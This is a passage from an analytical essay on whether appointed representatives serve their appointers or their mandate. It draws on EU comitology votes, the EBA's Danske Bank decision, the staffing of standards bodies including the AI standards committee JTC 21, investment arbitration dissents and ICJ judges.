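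In *The EU comitology system*, Blom-Hansen and Brandsma (2009) compared committees by asking the Danish and Dutch representatives on nearly all comitology committees in 2006 whether members bargained for national advantage or deliberated as experts. They found both, and the balance depended on the issues a committee handled. In their 2008 paper, they explain that committees are pushed towards bargaining when a decision's costs and benefits are uneven. A farm-trade rule, for example, can help one country's producers at another's expense. Denmark and the Netherlands are both rich northern countries, so the results may not be typical of other member states.

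Like the surveys of seconded experts, these studies can't show whether members act on the loyalties they report. They are also weak evidence of whether committees change people. *Committee Governance and Socialization in the European Union* (Quaglia, De Francesco and Radaelli, 2008) reviewed this research and found that most researchers had questioned their respondents only once and had not compared them with similar officials who stayed at home. Where researchers found that committees gave members a more European outlook, the effect was usually weak and often depended more on conditions in the member's own country than on the committee.

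### Counting the votes

Votes are evidence of how national officials behave on these committees, but the Commission's public register of comitology votes gives only the totals, so outsiders can't see how each country voted.

Committees almost always approve the Commission's drafts. In 2008 they rejected only 7 out of 2,185, but such figures are as ambiguous as those for 2005. *How consensual is comitology?* (Dehousse, Fernández Pasarín and Plaza, 2014) therefore measured dissent instead of rejections, and found that at least one country voted against or abstained in more than a quarter of the 2008 votes. The paper treats dissent as a sign that deliberation was absent or imperfect. That seems too strong, because experts can listen carefully to one another and still disagree.

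Fernández-Pasarín, Dehousse and Plaza (2021), in *Comitology*, extended the count to 7,337 votes from 2008 to 2013. Committees rejected nine drafts and approved 97 percent. They were unanimous in 77 percent of the votes, counting absent countries as agreeing, as the rules do. The study measured opposition as the votes against plus half of the abstentions, divided by all the votes at stake. In 1,486 of the remaining 1,662 cases, opposition was too low to block the draft.

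Countries dissented far more often when their votes had consequences. After the 2011 reform, they dissented in 21 percent of votes under the examination procedure but in fewer than 1 percent under the advisory one. Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues infer that governments insist on the examination procedure when they write laws on subjects they care about, and then care about the drafts as well. Officials may also see little point in recording dissent that the Commission can ignore.

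Dissent also varied widely by subject. Countries dissented in every vote on the EU budget, 68 percent of those on tax and customs, and about half of those on climate and the environment. They dissented in only 17 percent of votes on health and food safety, partly because the busy committee on medicines for human use usually settles matters in advance among the national medicines agencies.

Yet health and food safety also produced the most lopsided vote of all. In 2008 the Commission proposed rules for using antimicrobial substances to clean poultry carcasses, a practice that opponents call chlorinated chicken. Countries with 316 weighted votes opposed the draft, and those with the other 29 abstained. Because no country supported it, the vote can't show whether the officials were obeying their governments or thought the draft was bad.

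Votes that repeatedly divide countries are more informative, and genetically modified crops are the clearest case. By 2015, when the Commission reviewed the rules for authorising them in food and feed, member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against an authorisation, and the Commission had approved the products itself after each "no opinion". Officials had the same assessments from the EU's food safety agency, but some countries regularly voted yes and others regularly voted no. The delegate view predicts this pattern on subjects that voters care about.

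The EU votes on glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, show how literally an official may follow orders. On 9 November 2017, 14 countries voted to renew its approval for five years, 9 voted against and 5 abstained. Germany abstained because its agriculture ministry wanted the renewal, its environment ministry didn't, and Germany is supposed to abstain in Brussels when its ministries disagree. When the Appeal Committee met on 27 November, Germany voted in favour. The renewal passed with 18 countries for, 9 against and 1 abstaining, and it would have missed the population threshold without Germany's vote.

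The agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, had decided on the vote without his colleague's consent, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him for it. By obeying Schmidt, the German official broke the government's line. A committee member can thus follow one ministry's instructions faithfully while failing to represent the state that formally holds the seat. When the approval came up again in 2023, neither committee reached a qualified majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed it for ten years.

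If officials generally carried their ministers' disputes into the committees, committees should disagree more often about laws that had divided the ministers. *Unveiling Inconsistency* (Fernández Pasarín and Font, 2021) matched 2,726 committee votes from 2009 to 2018 with the 184 Council votes that adopted the underlying laws.

| Ministers' vote on the law | Committee votes | Committee votes with dissent |
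|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1,078 | 327 (30%) |
| Contested | 1,648 | 463 (28%) |

Committees were about equally likely to disagree whether or not ministers had disagreed over the law. This counts against a simple version of the delegate view, in which officials continue their ministers' disputes. It doesn't show that officials ignored their ministers, though, since a government that lost the argument over a law may not mind how the Commission words the annexes. Some countries may also have objected to a law for reasons unrelated to the details left to the committee.

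Fernández Pasarín and Font also found that each time the leading party changed in a member state between the two votes, the odds that one vote was unanimous and the other contested rose by about 2 percent. This fits the prediction that a new government sends new instructions. However, more governments change hands when the votes are further apart, and their models didn't include the length of the gap, so other changes over time could explain the result.

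### Supervisors judging supervisors

Defending a national interest is part of a comitology official's job. The European Banking Authority (EBA) checks that national supervisors apply EU banking law, and the heads of those supervisors sit on its board and vote. Unlike comitology officials, they must by law act "in the sole interest of the Union as a whole" and take no instructions from any government or other body.

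Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion of suspicious transactions passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. In September 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law by failing to stop them. EBA staff investigated, and a panel of the chair and six board members from uninvolved countries drafted a recommendation that found breaches by both supervisors.

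The full board rejected the recommendation on 16 April 2019. Two years later, the EBA released the voting record. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reported that only France voted for the recommendation and 13 countries, including Denmark and Estonia, voted against it. According to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021), 12 others abstained. At least five of the six authorities with members on the panel therefore did not support the panel's proposal.

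The board had legal reasons for its decision. The European Banking Authority's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019), a letter to the Commission, said that several members accepted, with hindsight, that the two supervisors had failed in some ways but didn't think this breached EU law. Many also thought the relevant duties in the banking and money-laundering directives weren't clear and unconditional enough to support that finding. Vixio reported that some members also doubted the factual basis of the investigation, and that the board discussed milder alternatives, such as a report on lessons learned.

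The two supervisors also defended their right to vote. The Danish FSA (2019) said the vote had followed the EBA's rules, including those on conflicts of interest, and that neither country's vote had been decisive. Its head, Jesper Berg, later told MLex that in most EU bodies countries take part in decisions that closely concern them, and that the "massive vote" showed there had been no breach.

The point about the outcome is correct, since the recommendation would still have lost by 11 votes to 1 without the two countries. But "massive" overstates 13 votes, two of them from the supervisors under investigation, on a board with 28 national members. The comparison with other EU bodies is also weak, because most of them don't require members to set aside their own country's interests.

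The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*, issued in February 2022, examined the conflict of interest. The EBA argued that its founding regulation hadn't provided for excluding anyone, and that the Commission had advised it that no member should lose the right to vote. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, replied that the EBA's own rules already barred members with a "material" conflict from voting, and she saw no good reason to treat institutional conflicts differently. In her view, the duty to act only in the EU's interest meant the Danish and Estonian members shouldn't have voted.

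The motives of the other eleven opponents are less clear. They may simply have found the legal case weak. But the European Court of Auditors found written evidence that people had lobbied panel members during their deliberations, and every supervisor on the board had reason to fear a precedent that could apply to its own mistakes.

An earlier case hints at the second explanation. In July 2018 the same board issued a recommendation over Pilatus Bank in Malta, and the Maltese member voted then too. But the authority accused of the breach was Malta's financial intelligence unit, which had no seat on the board. The members were willing to find against an outsider, but not against two colleagues in the later case. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only two cases and their facts are quite different.

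If the members were protecting one another, they were acting for their own institutions, and perhaps for the people they met at every board meeting, rather than as delegates of their governments in the usual sense. A ban on government instructions doesn't address either motive.

The EBA had at first refused to publish the votes, arguing that publicity would expose members to pressure to follow national interests. The Ombudsman answered that secrecy made pressure more likely, particularly from fellow members whose authorities were under investigation. Her argument seems stronger in this case because those members could already see or ask how others voted, so secrecy mainly kept the votes from the public.

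Since January 2020 the EBA's founding regulation has required members with a conflict of interest to stay out of the discussion and the vote. The EBA's new policy covers anyone who works for the accused authority or for another authority in the same country. Had these rules applied in 2019, they would have removed two of the 13 votes against and left the result unchanged. The EU later went further and moved the EBA's work on money laundering to a new authority in Frankfurt, whose executive board members work full-time and don't also run a national supervisor.

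### Hours in Brussels and orders from home

Time spent together doesn't seem to make committees more harmonious. Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.06) between how often a committee meets and how often it is unanimous. The test is imperfect, since a committee may meet often because its subject is contentious, and the people attending keep changing. In December 2010 Belgium sent seven officials to a meeting of the committee on agricultural markets, and a month later it sent two. Spain sent three people to each meeting, but from different ministries.

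Spending more time in a group seems to build some attachment to it. In the Maastricht survey, 57 percent of officials on Council working parties, which take up the most time, felt strong allegiance to their group, against 44 percent in comitology and 39 percent in expert groups. But working-party members were also the most likely to feel strong allegiance to their own government. This supports Egeberg and Trondal's claim that officials add loyalties without dropping old ones, and gives little reason to expect more meetings to produce more trustees.

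Instructions matter when governments give them, as the German vote on glyphosate showed, but governments often give none, which leaves the official no government position to go against. Some governments don't even send a representative. At least one member state was unrepresented in 44 percent of comitology votes in 2008 and in 20 percent in 2013.

How much an item matters at home is probably the best guide to how an official will behave. Medicines and genetically modified food both fall under health and food safety, and in both cases national officials vote on products that an EU agency has already assessed. The medicines committee is usually unanimous, while governments have been deadlocked over modified food for years. Public opposition to modified food can explain that difference, which the type of committee can't. The type of committee also depends partly on how much the subject matters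 at home, since governments choose the strict procedures for subjects on which they expect to disagree.

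## Experts on standards bodies

Unlike officials on comitology committees, who vote for their country, experts in ISO and IEC working groups officially speak only for themselves. A national standards body appoints them and later votes on the finished text. Their employers usually pay for their time, but the rules hardly mention employers.

### From working group to ballot

Suppose several countries want an international standard for measuring bias in software that screens job applicants. Each country belongs to ISO through one national standards body, such as AFNOR in France. The national body decides whether to join each committee as a *P-member*, which must take part and vote, or as an *O-member*, which only observes. The committee then sets up a working group, and the P-members name experts to it. AFNOR might name an engineer from a French company that sells recruitment software.

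The working group writes the draft and decides by consensus. In its guide for participants, ISO (2020) says "there are no votes". Under the ISO/IEC directives, the convenor who runs the group and the chair of the parent committee must both give up any national position. When the working group has finished, the committee's members comment on the draft. National bodies, including those that named no experts, may then vote on an enquiry draft and later on a final draft.

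AFNOR can choose the engineer as both a working-group expert and a delegate to committee meetings. P-members send delegations to these meetings, where a head of delegation makes sure that everyone presents the country's position. The engineer might therefore criticise AFNOR's preferred bias test in the working group and have to defend it in committee later that week.

Other standards bodies handle this quite differently.

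| Body | Who takes part | Whom they speak for | How the group decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC working group | Experts named by national bodies | Themselves | Consensus |
| ISO/IEC committee | National delegations | The national body | Vote of the P-members |
| IETF | Anyone who wants to | Themselves | "Rough consensus" |
| 3GPP | Employees of member companies | The company | Consensus, or a vote with a 71 percent threshold |
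| ITU | Governments, with companies in a lesser role | The government or company | Mostly consensus, with governments having the last word on sensitive texts |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet. It has no members, as *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) explains, and a working group's chair judges whether there is enough agreement, often by asking people to hum. The IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, said in 2025 that its principles include participation by individuals, whatever their affiliation, and judgement on technical merit, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy*.

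3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, writes the standards for mobile networks. Its participants openly represent the companies that send them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so its full members are states.

### The employer is missing from the rules

In the French engineer's case, no single body holds all five powers over a member. AFNOR nominates and appoints her, and her company pays her salary and travel. Neither has a formal right to instruct her in the working group, but either can cause her to leave it. Under ISO's guidance on the code of conduct, a national body can respond to misconduct by replacing an expert or refusing to support further participation, among other steps. Her company can give her other work without following any procedure. If she then stops attending, the convenor reports her as inactive, and ISO's central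 office may remove her.

Under the directives, she is not AFNOR's official representative. The clauses on working groups contain no similar sentence about her employer, although her employer probably cares much more about the outcome. AFNOR can accept either of two tests for bias, but a company whose product passes only one of them has a stake in which is chosen.

Drafters at ISO and IEC know that people can sit in different capacities. Some outside organisations send working groups representatives who speak officially for them. Advisory groups can include both people who give their own expert opinion and people who represent a national body's interests. But nobody sits officially as a company's employee, so colleagues have to work out how much of an expert's argument comes from the company.

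An expert who skews a draft in favour of her employer's product has departed from the mandate, but on the definition used here she isn't serving her appointer, because AFNOR, not her employer, appointed her. The distinction between employer and appointer matters less if AFNOR chose her because the company offered her time for free. A national body with a small budget will often have to take the experts that companies are willing to pay for, and companies are most willing when they have the most to gain.

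The current draft of the IETF's working-group guidelines also describes participants as individual contributors rather than formal representatives of organisations. The IETF makes an exception for the committee that fills its leadership posts, where no more than two voting members may have the same affiliation. Donald (2010), in *Public musing on the nature of IETF membership and employment status*, a message to the IETF's mailing list, explained that the rule followed several random draws in which one organisation got more than two seats and some people thought it looked dominant.

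### Whose employees become chairs

The chair of a working group decides when it has reached consensus, and so has more power than anyone else in the group. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021), Baron and Kanevskaia asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. *Research Policy* published the final version as *Wearing multiple hats* (2023).

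The 2021 paper uses 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, covering 43,209 people between 1994 and 2019, along with records of who chaired which group. From total attendance, Baron and Kanevskaia identified a Top 5 (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) and a Top 20, which includes those five. Between 2014 and 2017, these companies' employees held many more chairs than their share of attendance would suggest:

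| Share who work for | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any company | 86% | 97% | 52% | 73% |
| A Top 20 company | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| A Top 5 company | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |

Much of this reflects experience. IETF chairs had written an average of 12 RFCs, the documents the IETF publishes, compared with two for attendees. Chairs at 3GPP had about three and a half times as many recent patents as attendees. So Baron and Kanevskaia compared each new chair with the other people who had attended in the previous year, accounting for their attendance, patents and contributions. At both bodies, experience was the main predictor of who became chair. Baron and Kanevskaia concluded that working for a leading company still helped at the IETF but had no consistent effect at 3GPP, the reverse of what one would expect from the two sets of rules.

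The first set of estimates supports that contrast less well than the paper's summary implies. The coefficients imply that at 3GPP a Top 5 employee was 3.6 times as likely to become chair as someone from a company outside the Top 20, and still 2.1 times as likely after the adjustment for experience. At the IETF the figures are 1.3 and 1.1. The significant IETF result comes mostly from comparing Top 5 employees with those of the other large companies, who did rather badly. The 3GPP data cover only 110 appointments, against 585 at the IETF, so a fairly large effect there could easily miss statistical significance.

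Mergers give a better test. If Nokia buys a smaller company, that company's engineers get a new employer without changing jobs, and their talent stays the same. Baron and Kanevskaia compared the three years before a merger with the three years after. Moving to a Top 5 owner raised a person's chance of gaining a new chair position at the IETF by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. At 3GPP the estimate was slightly negative. The difference between the two estimates is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

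They suggest 3GPP's rules explain it. Because everyone there openly represents a company, 3GPP can regulate the companies. Candidates for chair need a letter of support from their employer, and a chair who changes employer needs a new letter and the group's consent to stay. The chair and vice-chair normally can't come from the same region or group of companies. The IETF treats everyone as an individual, so it has fewer ways to limit one employer's share of the chairs. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two organisations can't establish it. Baron's research centre has received funding from Qualcomm and Intel, both in the Top 20.

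Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that their study doesn't test whether a chair's employer gets a better standard, and they call for research on how chairs behave once appointed. The clearest evidence that an employer can gain comes from a court case they cite, American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel. In 1971 the vice-chair of a committee on boiler safety worked for McDonnell & Miller, which sold devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Hydrolevel had begun to sell a rival device. The vice-chair helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chair drafted the reply. The reply went out on the society's letterhead, but it didn't need the full committee's approval because it counted as an unofficial communication. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that the rival product was unsafe. In 1982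 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

That case involved deliberate misuse of a position, and it would be a mistake to treat it as typical. People have challenged the impartiality of IETF chairs several times, and the IETF's appeal bodies found no conflict arising from the chairs' employers. But those bodies draw their members from the same community, and an employer can influence a chair without leaving evidence.

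Other studies show that affiliation matters, but not whether experts put their employer's interests or the body's mandate first. Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) followed 73,764 participants from 2001 to 2023 in *Two decades of IETF affiliations*. People became more active for a short while after changing affiliation. A change also made a document more likely to become an RFC, but slowed its publication. An employer's support therefore seems to affect how much an expert does, but this doesn't show that it changes what the expert argues for.

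*Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted the representatives each organisation assigned to groups at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web. Google had the most by a wide margin. A few organisations also dominated the chartered groups more than the other groups, and chance would produce a difference this large only about 1 percent of the time. One likely reason is the membership fee, which favours large organisations. Having more representatives can make a position look popular, but the count doesn't measure what happened to Google's proposals.

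An individual's reputation matters too. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming used a natural experiment to show that IETF participants pay more attention to proposals from high-status authors. The finding concerns the status of individuals rather than their employers, but a company can hire high-status people.

### Lenovo's vote on 5G

In 2016, 3GPP had to choose a channel coding method for 5G. Channel coding adds extra bits to a radio signal so that a phone can correct errors in what it receives. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei backed polar codes, a newer method, while the American chip company Qualcomm and others backed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. A company with patents on the winning method could expect licence fees for years.

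According to TechNode (2018), the first vote concerned the channel that carries users' data. Only Huawei voted for polar codes alone. Lenovo, another Chinese company, voted for LDPC alone, and most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of the two. LDPC won. A second vote, in November 2016, concerned the channel that carries control signals. This time Lenovo voted for polar codes, which won.

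Few people outside the industry cared until May 2018, when the voting details spread on the Chinese internet and people accused Lenovo of betraying a Chinese company. Lenovo's retired founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published a statement with the company's chairman. Sixth Tone's *China's tech luminaries back Lenovo amid public backlash* reported that Liu described a "war" against the company's honour, stressed that Lenovo had supported Huawei in the later vote, and wrote that Chinese companies "should be united and not torn apart by outsiders".

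China Policy's *global 5G standards* reports that Lenovo vice president Huang Ying took a different line, saying that such debates are mainly technical and concern company interests, not national ones, and that many other Chinese and foreign firms had also preferred LDPC. Huang was right under 3GPP's rules, because a Lenovo delegate is there to represent Lenovo. Lenovo's support wouldn't have won Huawei the data channel anyway, since Huawei was alone in voting for pure polar codes.

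But Liu, the more senior of the two, accepted the critics' premise that Chinese companies ought to stick together. He argued that Lenovo had done so when it mattered, rather than defending its right to vote against Huawei. The public had treated Lenovo's delegate as China's, and Liu accepted this.

The outcry came 18 months after the votes, so it can't have influenced them, and it doesn't prove that any company has voted differently since. It does show what a Chinese company now risks by voting against a national champion. The votes only had to be public for this to happen, and nobody with formal power over Lenovo's delegate needed to act. The European Banking Authority raised this danger when it refused to publish its own votes.

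American officials have also treated companies' employees as representatives of their countries. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that people from Huawei and China Mobile held key posts at the ITU and 3GPP and might be able to steer standards towards their companies, at the expense of American ones. Baron and Kanevskaia quote this testimony as an example of the policy debate. Their data cover who gets the posts but not what the holders do there, so they can't settle whether Krebs was right.

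### Who writes the AI standards

The members of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, are national standards bodies, so its membership list shows countries but not the companies whose staff fill the working groups.

JTC 21, the European committee, is run jointly by CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, its remit is to produce standards that "underpin primarily EU legislation" and to consider adopting international ones, including SC 42's. If an expert persuades SC 42 to adopt a position, that position may therefore also enter European standards.

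JTC 21 has unusual legal importance because it drafts the *harmonised standards* for the AI Act. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standard turns a vague requirement in the Act, such as the duty to deal with bias in training data, into a specific list of checks, so its writers have considerable influence over how demanding the law is.

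For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants and sorted them by affiliation. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, 16 percent (about 23 people) came from academia and 9 percent (about 13) from civil society. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the business share as 55 percent, or about 79 people. The remaining fifth or so of participants presumably includes officials and staff of national standards bodies.

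The count has weaknesses. Because CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership, the campaigners had to find the names themselves, and some kinds of participant may be easier to find than others. One of their examples is an Oracle executive who wrote on LinkedIn of being "proud" of the company's role in AI standards. The count also adds consultants to company employees, although a consultant may be working for a public client. Finally, it measures attendance rather than influence, although an engineer who drafts the text matters more than several who only listen.

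The 55 percent share is not exceptional either. In Baron and Kanevskaia's data, companies employed 52 percent of IETF attendees and 86 percent of 3GPP's, though their categories may not exactly match the campaigners'. JTC 21 is fairly mixed for a technical standards body. The campaigners have a better argument in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), which points out that earlier harmonised standards dealt with things like machine safety and chemicals in toys, whereas JTC 21's will put rules on fundamental rights and fairness into practice.

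The campaigners asked the Commission whether it had official figures and how it prevented a few large companies from capturing the process. The European Commission (2025) replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that it was "much more than usual" involved in the work, with several officials following the discussions. Having officials in the room is a safeguard because they can warn the Commission early about a one-sided draft, but it doesn't show outsiders who the other participants are.

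Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 and which interests they represent, that the minutes were not public, and that large technology companies dominated the committee. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, and the Commission sent a formal reply. The demand for a published list is hard to argue with, since anyone who disputes the campaigners' 55 percent figure would need that list to prove them wrong.

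The drafts fell well behind the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed them up. The measures allowed a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard that passed its enquiry vote to be published without the usual second vote. Companies can't prepare to follow unfinished standards, so the measures were understandable. But they also concentrated the drafting among fewer people and removed one of the national bodies' two chances to reject a standard.

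### Can consensus restrain interested experts?

Defenders of the present system usually argue that the experts with an interest in a standard are also the ones who understand the technology, and that consensus stops any of them from abusing their position.

The people who chair groups at 3GPP and the IETF are generally far more accomplished than the average attendee, and the big companies employ many of them. A working group without anyone who has built a recruitment system would probably write a bias test for such systems that nobody could carry out.

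But the French engineer's expertise covers only part of the question. She knows how to compare the rates at which the software selects men and women, and how large a sample the comparison needs. How big a difference is unacceptable is a legal and moral question, on which she has no special authority. A rejected applicant or a discrimination lawyer has at least as good a claim to an opinion. If engineers settle that threshold as a technical parameter, the employer's interest can prevail without anyone acting in bad faith.

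Consensus rules work well when companies' interests conflict, since each company has both the motive and the expertise to catch another's self-serving proposal. Huawei couldn't get polar codes adopted for the data channel because rival companies had patents and products of their own to protect. On AI and fundamental rights, however, companies that compete for customers may all prefer a test that is cheap to pass, in which case the objection has to come from someone else.

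Consensus entitles the thirteen people from civil society to a hearing when they object, but they have to be in the right meeting to do so. JTC 21 works on several standards at once over several years. A company can assign an engineer to each working group as part of the job, whereas a charity may have one person for all of them. *From TCP/IP to MCP* reports that even the IETF, which is open to anyone, has what some critics call "cultural barriers to openness", including confrontational working practices that keep non-profit organisations out.

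National ballots may not correct a lopsided draft. ISO/IEC requires national bodies to take account of "all relevant interests" at home before they vote. But if the companies that sent the experts also dominate the national discussion, as Büthe and Mattli's account of standard-setting would suggest, the ballot will mostly confirm what the experts agreed. Most standards bodies have formal rules on openness, balance and appeals, but Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2022), in *Balance and Standardization*, note that scholars have paid relatively little attention to the balance rules, so there is little evidence on how well they work.

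The legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author, Shaw, argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit themselves, and they give JTC 21's work as an example. Where a standard involves serious political disagreement, they want the Commission to issue *common specifications* instead. Under the AI Act, the Commission adopts these through the examination procedure, so the final say on a test for bias would pass from company engineers to a comitology committee. Its members may follow their governments' instructions and, according to the Maastricht survey, often listen to firms at home.

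## Selection or pressure, and which rules address each

Giving a decision to national officials instead of company engineers changes who appoints the members, but the new appointers have the same two methods as the old ones. They can pressure members, or they can choose members who already agree with them. A rule against recalling members would let a representative who fears their ministry act independently, but it would change nothing for one who already agrees with it. The rule might even backfire, because a ministry that can't recall its representatives has more reason to screen candidates before appointing them.

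A biased vote looks the same either way, so researchers need situations in which only one of the two causes could be at work.

### How to tell them apart

One way to separate selection from pressure is to follow the same people through a change in the rules. For example, a court's judges might side with their own government in 80 percent of its cases, while their colleagues side with it in 50 percent. If the court then abolishes second terms, for sitting judges as well as new ones, and the same judges' support for their own government drops to 70 percent, selection can't explain the drop. About 10 points of the original 30-point gap would seem to have come from the hope of reappointment.

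The other 20 points could be selection or a shared outlook, but could also include other kinds of pressure, such as the hope of a ministry job after the court. The court may also have changed in other ways over the same years, so the usual safeguard is a comparison group. If judges who were already in their last term became 4 points less favourable to their governments over the same period, the reform probably accounts for only 6 of the 10 points. Heinemann and Kemper followed individuals without relying on a reform, comparing each central bank governor only with himself or herself as debt at home rose.

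Where no rule has changed, researchers can compare members who may seek another term with members who may not. This test is rougher because members in a final term are usually older, and their governments, presumably satisfied with their conduct, have already reappointed them once. Loyal members are therefore likely to be over-represented among those who cannot seek another term.

The best way to tell selection from pressure is to assign appointees to appointers at random. Appointers then can't pick allies, so any remaining bias toward them must come from the appointment itself. No government or company would agree to this for a real seat, so researchers have to use hypothetical cases.

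### Arbitrators and the parties that choose them

When a foreign investor accuses a state of breaking an investment treaty, a tribunal of three arbitrators usually decides the case. The investor appoints one, the state appoints another, and the third presides. All three must be impartial, including the two the parties appointed.

Van den Berg surveyed about 150 published awards and decisions in a study that first appeared in 2011, which he recounts in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015). He found 34 cases with a separate opinion by a party-appointed arbitrator, and in all 34 the arbitrator who wrote it had been appointed by the side that lost, at least in part. If appointment made no difference, the winner's appointee would write such opinions about as often as the loser's, and the chance of all 34 coming from the losing side would be 1 in 2³⁴, or about one in 17 billion.

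That rules out chance, but not selection. Charles Brower, a veteran arbitrator, and Charles Rosenberg replied that dissents reflect a "shared outlook" between arbitrators and the parties that appointed them. Van den Berg answered that this might explain some of the opinions but hardly all. However, a party to a large claim can hire lawyers who know the record of every leading arbitrator, and if they choose well enough, selection alone could produce 34 out of 34. The result therefore shows that the cause is strong, but not whether it is selection or pressure.

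Van den Berg also gives an example that hints at incentives. In a 2007 case against Russia, the tribunal agreed that one article of a treaty gave it no jurisdiction, but one arbitrator added that this shouldn't count as his opinion on similar claims in other cases. Van den Berg asked whether the arbitrator was thinking of future appointments. The question is fair, though a lawyer might also add such a statement out of caution.

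In the 78 percent of cases without a dissent, the losing side's appointee apparently went along with the result. If both appointees had acted purely as delegates, nearly every tribunal would have split. Some of these arbitrators may have signed in return for a concession, such as lower damages, and the published award wouldn't reveal such a trade. Van den Berg nevertheless considers a 22 percent dissent rate high, because the rate in commercial arbitration is around 8 percent.

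Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, studied a larger dataset than van den Berg's, covering 472 arbitrators and all known cases completed by 2022, and found a weaker pattern. In arbitrators' first dissents, claimants' appointees favoured the claimant 70 percent of the time and states' appointees favoured the state 76 percent of the time. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that the two studies' results may differ because of which cases they included or how they classified opinions.

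They then looked at the dissenters' later careers. After a first dissent in favour of an investor, an arbitrator was 19 percentage points more likely to appear in later cases as an investor's appointee, and after a dissent in favour of a state, 27 points more likely to appear as a state's appointee. Dissenters of both kinds were less likely to preside over a tribunal, a job that usually requires the approval of both sides' appointees.

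Peinhardt and Miller stress that these are correlations. An arbitrator's strong views might have led to the dissents and also attracted like-minded clients, without either causing the other. Even if the dissents did bring in work, the result fits both selection and pressure. A party that hires an arbitrator after reading a dissent is selecting someone who shares its views, and an arbitrator who expects this has an incentive to dissent. Renewable seats therefore combine selection and pressure, since each reappointment is also a new selection.

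To separate selection from pressure, Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev ran an experiment, reported in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017). They explain that records of past disputes can't settle the matter because parties don't choose arbitrators at random. So they gave professional arbitrators a short description of an imaginary case and asked how the two sides should share the costs of the arbitration. They told some participants, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them, and gave the others a *blind appointment*, in which arbitrators don't know who chose them.

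*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Puig's Wolters Kluwer post about the project, reports that among 266 participants, those who believed a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand, and selection can't explain the difference.

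Puig and Strezhnev call this an *affiliation effect*, a predisposition to favour whoever made the appointment, even in someone who is trying to be neutral. It is hard to classify as instruction or incentive, because nobody told the participants what to decide and the imaginary party had no fees or future cases to offer. They may have carried over a habit from a market in which future work depends on pleasing clients, or they may have felt loyal to a party that had shown confidence in them. Either way, they were serving the appointer under the definition used here, because the appointment itself changed how they judged the case.

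The experiment concerned costs, on which arbitrators have wide discretion, and it can't show how one person's bias affects a tribunal of three. It also gave participants an obvious side to favour. On a panel that writes reports, members often won't know what their appointer thinks of a paragraph, and the appointer may have no opinion. The affiliation effect is probably smaller there, except on passages that directly concern the appointer.

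### Judges and their home states

The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states. Its fifteen permanent judges serve nine-year renewable terms. A state that appears before the court with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may appoint an *ad hoc* judge for that case.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. The votes they counted for an earlier draft, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (2004), show how large the effect was:

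| Judge's tie to the state | Votes for the state | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent judge, own country | 49 of 56 | 88% |
| Ad hoc judge, appointing state | 94 of 104 | 90% |
| No tie, state that brought the case | 656 of 1,356 | 48% |
| No tie, state defending the case | 638 of 1,358 | 47% |

The first two rows are a rough test of whether selection or pressure causes the bias. A state picks its ad hoc judge after the dispute has begun, when it knows which arguments it needs the judge to accept. Permanent judges were usually on the court before the dispute reached it, and they may want another term. Ad hoc judges should therefore be much more loyal than permanent ones if the main cause is choosing a judge to suit the case, and less loyal if it is the hope of re-election. There is hardly any difference between the two groups.

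This doesn't exclude either cause, since the two could cancel out, and 56 votes are too few to reveal a modest difference. But it suggests that much of the bias comes from something both groups share. Posner and de Figueiredo point out that most judges on the court have strong emotional ties to their countries and have spent their careers serving them as diplomats, legal advisers, administrators or politicians. They list this psychological influence alongside material incentives and selection, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

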